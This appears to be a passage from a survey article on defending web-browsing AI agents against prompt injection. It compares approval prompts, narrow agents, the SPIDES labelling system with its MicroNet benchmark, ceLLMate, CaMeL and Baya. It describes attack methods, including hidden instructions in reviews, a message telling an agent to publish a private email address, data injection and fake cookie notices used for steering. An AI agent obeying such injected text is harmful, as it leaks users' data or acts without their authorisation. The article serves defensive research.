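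Zverev and colleagues raise a more basic problem. The same click command might follow a link, send a request to another site or delete an account, depending on the element and the page's scripts. The agent's software can't reliably predict the effect because it depends on the site's own code. Allowing clicks freely will therefore let some harmful ones through, but treating every click as dangerous will lead to constant approval requests.

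Another defense is to check the request that the browser sends after the click. According to Zverev and colleagues, ceLLMate does this with a map that websites must publish, linking their web requests to meaningful actions such as placing an order. It can then block requests that fall outside the policy for the user's task, whatever the button's label. However, ceLLMate doesn't track whether hostile text influenced a request that the policy allows, so an order for the wrong laptop would still go through.

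### Approval without reading

All three designs leave some cases that software can't settle. Chrome and SOPGuard pass many of those to the user, which works only if the user pays attention. Vardanyan warns of "permission overload", in which people who receive many requests start approving them out of habit. One participant in the W3C session called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem for systems that depend on a person's approval.

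Suppose an agent asks for approval ten times a day and one request in 5,000 results from an attack. On average, the user would approve harmless requests for more than a year before a harmful one appeared. By then, after thousands of harmless requests, they would see little reason to keep reading them.

Giving users more information doesn't necessarily help. Trail of Bits considers showing them the exact text that a tool is about to pass to the model, which would reveal instructions hidden in the page. But it expects people to accept long documents without reading them, and calls the result "security theater". It thinks previews are more useful for short texts, or when software highlights the suspicious parts.

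The better replies involve asking the user less often. Chrome reserves most of its confirmations for sensitive sites and consequential actions, so a user comparing laptops might never get one. Another idea from the W3C session is to ask at the start of a task. For example, the user would grant access to Gmail for that task or one part of it, and the agent would be logged out of everything else. The laptop errand would need one request, for access to the document. Such a request is also easier to judge, because the user has just described the task and no web page could have influenced the agent yet.

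An agent can still misuse any permission the user granted at the start, so a purchase probably needs its own confirmation. The browser has to display that confirmation outside the web page because, as another participant noted, an agent can click "yes" when a website asks whether the user is sure.

### The case for narrow agents

Vardanyan concludes that developers should build several agents, each with access to a few sites and tools, and enforce those limits in ordinary code, rather than try to make one agent safe for every task. Vardanyan argues that a general agent with the user's email, bank and documents has too much access for any model to protect, and that attackers can also fool a second model if it reads the same hostile pages.

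Vardanyan describes three kinds of narrow agent:

| Agent | What it can do | Limits in code |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Read and summarise pages, or guide the user through a site | No clicking, typing or new tabs |
| Research agent | Navigate and click, and often type only in search bars | A fixed list of sites, and no clicks on elements labelled "send", "post" or "delete" |
| Data entry agent | Fill in particular forms | One tab or workflow, often with no way to leave the site |

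For the laptop errand, a research agent could collect the specifications from the two shops, and a data entry agent could write them into the document. A hostile review might still corrupt the comparison, but the research agent couldn't open the document, and the data entry agent couldn't visit another site.

Code can also impose limits within a single site, which partly addresses same-origin harm. If a recruiter's agent needs LinkedIn profiles but not private messages, the software can remove the inbox from each page before the model receives it. The agent then can't leak the messages, even if an attacker fools it. This wouldn't help a user who wants the agent to read private messages, as in the Instagram attack.

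The rules about labels are less dependable. Vardanyan's software blocks clicks on elements whose labels contain words such as "refund", "delete" or "transfer" unless the user confirms. This works fairly well against a hostile reviewer on an honest shop's page, who can't rename the shop's buttons, but an attacker who owns the whole site can label the purchase button "Continue". The rule also misses the many buttons that have no label, and it would interrupt someone who wanted to delete a row from their own table.

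Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, describes attacks others have carried out on general agents but doesn't test narrow agents against attackers. The argument for narrow agents rests mainly on how their limits work. That is reasonable for a fixed list of sites, because code that blocks all other addresses will still block them when an attacker writes a better injection.

The main drawback is that the agent becomes less flexible, because somebody has to choose its sites, tools and forbidden actions. A company that updates the same customer records every day can do this once. Someone who compares laptops today and books a dentist appointment tomorrow would need a new configuration for each task, and would probably prefer to do the task themselves. Trail of Bits similarly recommends replacing broad tools with separate ones for services such as Gmail, but acknowledges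 that a browser might need dozens of them and still struggle with an unfamiliar site.

Chrome's origin sets can be seen as an attempt to provide some of the same protection without the configuration. The gating function in effect creates a narrow agent for each task and discards it afterwards. A person fixes Vardanyan's list in advance, while Chrome's software has to infer the list from a request that may be vague. "Compare these two laptops" implies a short list of sites, but "find me a good laptop" could justify opening almost any shop on the web, including one an attacker has just set up.

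## Can an agent work if the model that acts never reads untrusted text?

Chrome's checks are designed to limit the damage when a hostile page misleads the model that chooses each action. SPIDES, published by Zverev and colleagues in October 2026, is designed to keep untrusted text away from that model. It uses information-flow control, a method from conventional software security. The agent's software labels each piece of data, carries the labels over to anything derived from it, and uses them to decide which actions need the user's approval.

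In tests, agents completed most of their tasks this way, but they still saw some hidden values, which they asked for one to three times per task on average, depending on the model.

### Labels for integrity and readers

Each page element has two labels. The integrity label is either Trusted or Untrusted. The other label lists who may read the element, which can include the user and any number of origins. For example, anyone may read a product's price, but only the user and the shop may read a saved card.

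The user keeps a list of trusted origins, and the operators of those sites add the labels to their HTML. An element without a label inherits one from the nearest labelled element that contains it. If no containing element has a label, SPIDES treats the element as Trusted and open to everyone, so a shop that forgets to label its reviews exposes the agent to them.

On every other site, SPIDES treats all content as Untrusted and open to everyone. It ignores any labels there, because an attacker could have written them. It also assumes the user has accounts only on listed sites, so the other sites hold none of the user's private data.

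The conversion from HTML to an accessibility tree has to preserve the labels. Playwright often merges several elements into one line, such as the shop's words "Latest review:" and the review itself. Zverev and colleagues modified Playwright to record which characters came from which element, so SPIDES can hide the review and leave the shop's words visible.

The agent's context has the same two labels. It starts as Trusted and open to everyone, and its labels become stricter when the model reads something more restricted. To avoid this, SPIDES replaces restricted text with a variable, such as [var_2]:

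```
hide a piece of text if
    the context is Trusted and the text is Untrusted
or  the context has a reader who may not read the text
```

The invented shop page contains a pair of earphones priced at £79, a customer review with a hidden instruction, and the last digits of a saved card. The model would receive:

| Element | Labels | At the start | After the model asks for the card | If it asks for the review instead |
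|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and price | Trusted, everyone | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Customer review | Untrusted, everyone | [var_2] | [var_2] | Visible |
| Saved card | Trusted, user and shop | [var_3] | Visible | [var_3] |

Asking for the card leaves the context Trusted but limits its readers to the user and the shop, while asking for the review makes the context Untrusted.

The model can often use a variable without seeing its value. It can put [var_3] into a tool call, and the software fills in the real text. It can also pass a variable and a question to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes a new variable.

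### Two rules for actions

SPIDES checks tool calls against two rules. The trusted-action rule requires that neither the context nor the values in the call contain anything labeled untrusted. The permitted-flow rule requires that the site receiving the data be allowed to read everything private in the context and the call.

| Action | What SPIDES requires |
|---|---|
| Read the page, wait, or switch tabs | Nothing |
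| Fill in a field or choose an option without submitting, on any site | Either rule |
| Click, press a key, open an address or submit a form on a trusted site | The trusted-action rule |
| Do any of those on another site | Either rule |
| Run code in the browser | SPIDES always blocks this |

If a call doesn't meet its requirement, SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

Trusted sites get the stricter rule because the user has accounts there, so a click could spend money or delete something. A click on an unfamiliar site can do little except send data. Zverev and colleagues would prefer to check whether the user is logged in, but this is hard to track, partly because logging in to one site can open an account on another.

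"Either rule" means that private data may go to any site as long as nothing untrusted influenced the decision. This spares the user a warning when they ask the agent to copy an address from one account to another. But an agent can still disclose private data by mistake. The agents in the *GapLeak* experiments did so without any attacker, and SPIDES wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from doing the same on a trusted site.

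### When the agent has to look

If both shops in the laptop errand are on the user's list, the acting model can read their prices and write the comparison without any approvals. If the second shop isn't on the list, the acting model can't see any of its page. A quarantined model can still extract the price into a variable, which the acting model then types into the document. The shop could give a false price, but its text can't redirect the agent.

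Ordering the better-reviewed laptop is harder. A quarantined model can turn the reviews into scores, but the scores are Untrusted too, so they stay hidden from the acting model. The acting model has to reveal them to choose a laptop. That makes the context Untrusted, so clicking "Buy" then needs the user's approval. With Nikolić and colleagues' content masking, the acting model can read a numerical score and place the order without asking the user.

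The context's labels never loosen during the task, so every later click on a trusted site also needs approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues propose asking the user to vouch for a piece of text instead. In their example, an email gives the agent ten jobs, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if the user endorses the email without noticing a hostile instruction in it, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted.

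The published rules apply to each call separately, which seems to leave one gap. Suppose a hostile message contains a false account number. The agent could type it into a payment form as a variable, which the permitted-flow rule allows, and then click "Send" from a context that is still Trusted. No attack in the tests succeeded this way, so the software may also track what is in the form.

### The MicroNet tests

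Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list and labelled them by hand or with software they had checked. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, and 22 of them require moving data between sites.

It also has 56 attacks, placed on attackers' own sites, in users' posts and in third-party frames. Half are meant to make the agent take an unauthorised action, and half are meant to leak private data. Fifty use injected instructions, and the other six use data injection.

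The tests assume that the attacker controls the output of any model that reads untrusted content. When an injected instruction reached the acting model, the test software discarded the model's reply and substituted tool calls that served the attacker. The results for these attacks therefore don't depend on how well a model resists injected instructions. For data injection, the researchers used the models' actual replies because they couldn't predict every query an agent would make about the false data.

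They ran the benchmark five times with each of five models. The table combines their separate results for different kinds of task and attack:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Tasks completed, content masking | Successful attacks, SOPGuard | Successful attacks, content masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 67.5% | 57.9% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% | 42.9% | 58.2% | 6.8% |
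| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 48.9% | 53.2% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 58.2% | 65.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% | 56.1% | 73.2% | 6.1% |

No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any model. This was expected because the labels were correct and the simulated user never approved a request that an attacker had influenced. The test shows that the software follows its rules, but it can't show how often real sites and users would meet those conditions.

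Task completion rates are more informative. SPIDES lowered them by 5 to 11 percentage points for the two GPT models and Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it, because SPIDES avoided some refusals. Some tasks included login details or phishing messages, and the provider's safety filters blocked the undefended model's replies. SPIDES hid that material from the acting model.

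All the successful attacks on content masking used data injection, which worked in 43% to 63% of attempts. Zverev and colleagues also tested a stricter version in which the quarantined model can write free text but the acting model never sees it. This version comes closest to testing an agent that never reads untrusted text. It blocked every attack without asking the user for anything, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model. With GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, it completed about 70% of tasks.

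SOPGuard's results here are worse than those of Wang and colleagues, who recorded no violations with it on their own benchmark. That benchmark tested only transfers of data from one site to another, which is what SOPGuard checks. In one MicroNet attack, a direct message contains instructions to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same social network. The attack succeeded in all 25 runs with SOPGuard, which never asked for approval. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile but stopped it from clicking "Save changes", because the message had made the context Untrusted.

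SOPGuard can also request approval when there is no danger. One harmless task was to check a discount on a deals site against the regular price on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard requested approval in every run, 33 times in total. SPIDES requested it nine times, all in four of the 25 runs, and never simply because data had crossed between sites.

### Approvals and cost

Overall, though, SPIDES interrupts the user more, asking for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Zverev and colleagues reply that SOPGuard requests fewer approvals because it offers less protection. They also tested the defences with a limit of eight approvals per task, making the others request every approval needed to match SPIDES's guarantees. Under these conditions, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard and content masking with every model.

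That is a fair comparison of the designs, but it depends on an ideal user. The simulated user approved every request in the ordinary tasks and, in the attacks, refused any request that the attacker had influenced. For data injection, another model judged whether the attacker had influenced the request. A real user who gives an agent ten tasks a day would face about 18 requests a day, and confirmation fatigue could undermine the guarantee.

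SPIDES also roughly doubles the cost of running the model, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists the overhead of information-flow control as an obstacle for agents that need to respond quickly.

### Who would label the pages?

SPIDES needs the operators of real websites to add labels, as the researchers did for MicroNet. Zverev and colleagues compare these labels to accessibility information, which many sites already provide. But Vardanyan found buttons without accessibility labels, which makes the comparison less reassuring than they intend.

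This may take little work for a site that wants to do it. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the untrusted regions of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. One rule can cover every review on a site because the reviews share an HTML structure. SPIDES would need more rules because they must also specify who may read each private element.

For sites that don't help identify their untrusted regions, Nikolić and colleagues had a language model infer them. They first removed all the text from the HTML so that it couldn't influence the model's labels. The model missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, but 5.8% of the groups on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab were false negatives.

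Missing even one untrusted element can let an attack succeed. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately marked a hostile GitLab post as trusted, the attack success rate rose from zero to 6%, still below the 17% with no defence. Once the acting model had read the post, its safety depended on its own resistance to injections.

Code that the site itself loads can also make labels wrong. A compromised advertising script, like the one Lee and colleagues simulated, could relabel a hostile review as trusted. Zverev and colleagues accept that such an attack would defeat SPIDES and rely on existing web defences to stop it.

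If the user leaves their bank off their list of trusted sites, SPIDES treats their account details as public. If they add a dishonest shop, the shop can label its own hostile text as trusted. Most people would need a ready-made list, and Zverev and colleagues suggest starting from public databases of reputable sites. Nikolić and colleagues note that about 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic. A fairly short list would therefore cover a lot of browsing, but it would be less useful to someone looking for a cheap laptop in unfamiliar shops.

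Finally, the labels for readers specify whole sites rather than individual people, so the permitted-flow rule alone can't distinguish a message to a friend from a message to a stranger on the same social network. SPIDES would normally still stop a hijacked agent at the click on "Send".

### Rules for web requests

ceLLMate lets the acting model read everything and checks the requests that the browser sends. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, chose this approach because an agent can reach the same result in many ways. When they stopped an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the link. Placing an order on Amazon, however, always sends the same kind of request to the same kind of address.

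The site or another trusted party writes policies for the actions in the site's published map. Before the task starts, a model reads the user's request and selects the policies the task needs, such as permission to buy something for up to $50. The user can correct the selection before approving it. No web page has influenced the selection, because the agent hasn't opened one yet.

Three models from 2025 each chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of tasks in every category tested. Their errors included confusing a wish list with a shopping cart. Meng and colleagues also wrote scripts that attempted 12 attacks on GitLab directly, as a completely hijacked agent might. ceLLMate blocked all 12 and slowed page navigation by only 7% to 15%.

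With ceLLMate, the user gives one approval at the start, while SPIDES might interrupt several times. ceLLMate also works with an ordinary agent. But it would let an order for the wrong laptop through, whereas SPIDES would ask first because the agent had read the reviews.

ceLLMate needs help from websites too, and a site without a complete map gets no protection for the missing actions. The user also has to name the sites. ceLLMate grants no access for a request such as "purchase a coffee maker", so "find me a good laptop" would fail as well.

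### Plans made before seeing the page

In the version of CaMeL for computer use, the planner finishes the whole plan before any model looks at the screen, so the system needs no labels or maps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) tests how much an agent can do this way on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks.

The design reportedly keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from the 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could complete, with the defended agent allowed five attempts at each. With one attempt, the defended agent completed 28% of them.

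The researchers instructed the planner to have each step look at the screen, check a prediction about it, and then act. This raised the success rate within three attempts from 18% to 58% on a set of 60 tasks. The choice of planning model mattered more than the choice of screen-reading model, so newer planners should do better still.

Branch Steering, as with the fake cookie notice, remains a weakness. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking a second model to confirm the first model's findings, but their attacks got past both. ceLLMate would block the resulting visit to an attacker's site if the user's policies didn't allow it, so the two approaches could work together.

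Baya, a newer system presented in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), avoids the screen altogether. It gives the planning model a list of operations for each site, such as searching for products, with a description of each. The model writes a program from these operations and tests it on made-up data. Separate software then runs the program on the live site. If it fails, the model gets an error message containing no website content and can revise the program up to three times.

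| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with the same site operations | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Ordinary agent using only the browser | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

Baya was slower than the unprotected agents but completed more tasks, which is unusual for a security measure. Part of the advantage came from the site operations, which also helped the ordinary agent. On GitLab, the one site where the researchers tested content masking, Baya completed 17.6 percentage points more tasks.

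However, Chow and colleagues had to build the list of operations for each site by hand. One simulated forum had an official programming interface with 16 operations, enough for only a third of its tasks. They also excluded attacks that change the result of a task without adding steps to it, so a hostile seller could still trick Baya into buying the wrong product.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same Berkeley group, estimates how many tasks could work this way if every site had a complete interface. The researchers reviewed 860 tasks from the WebArena benchmark by hand. A fixed program could do 81% of them without calling a model while it ran. The other 19% needed a model to interpret some text, but none needed a new plan halfway through.

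Some user requests don't fit this pattern. Piet and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to read the user's emails and complete all the action items in them. Baya can't do that safely, because the steps come from the emails. A SPIDES agent could reveal the emails and carry on, but the user would then have to approve each action on a trusted site.
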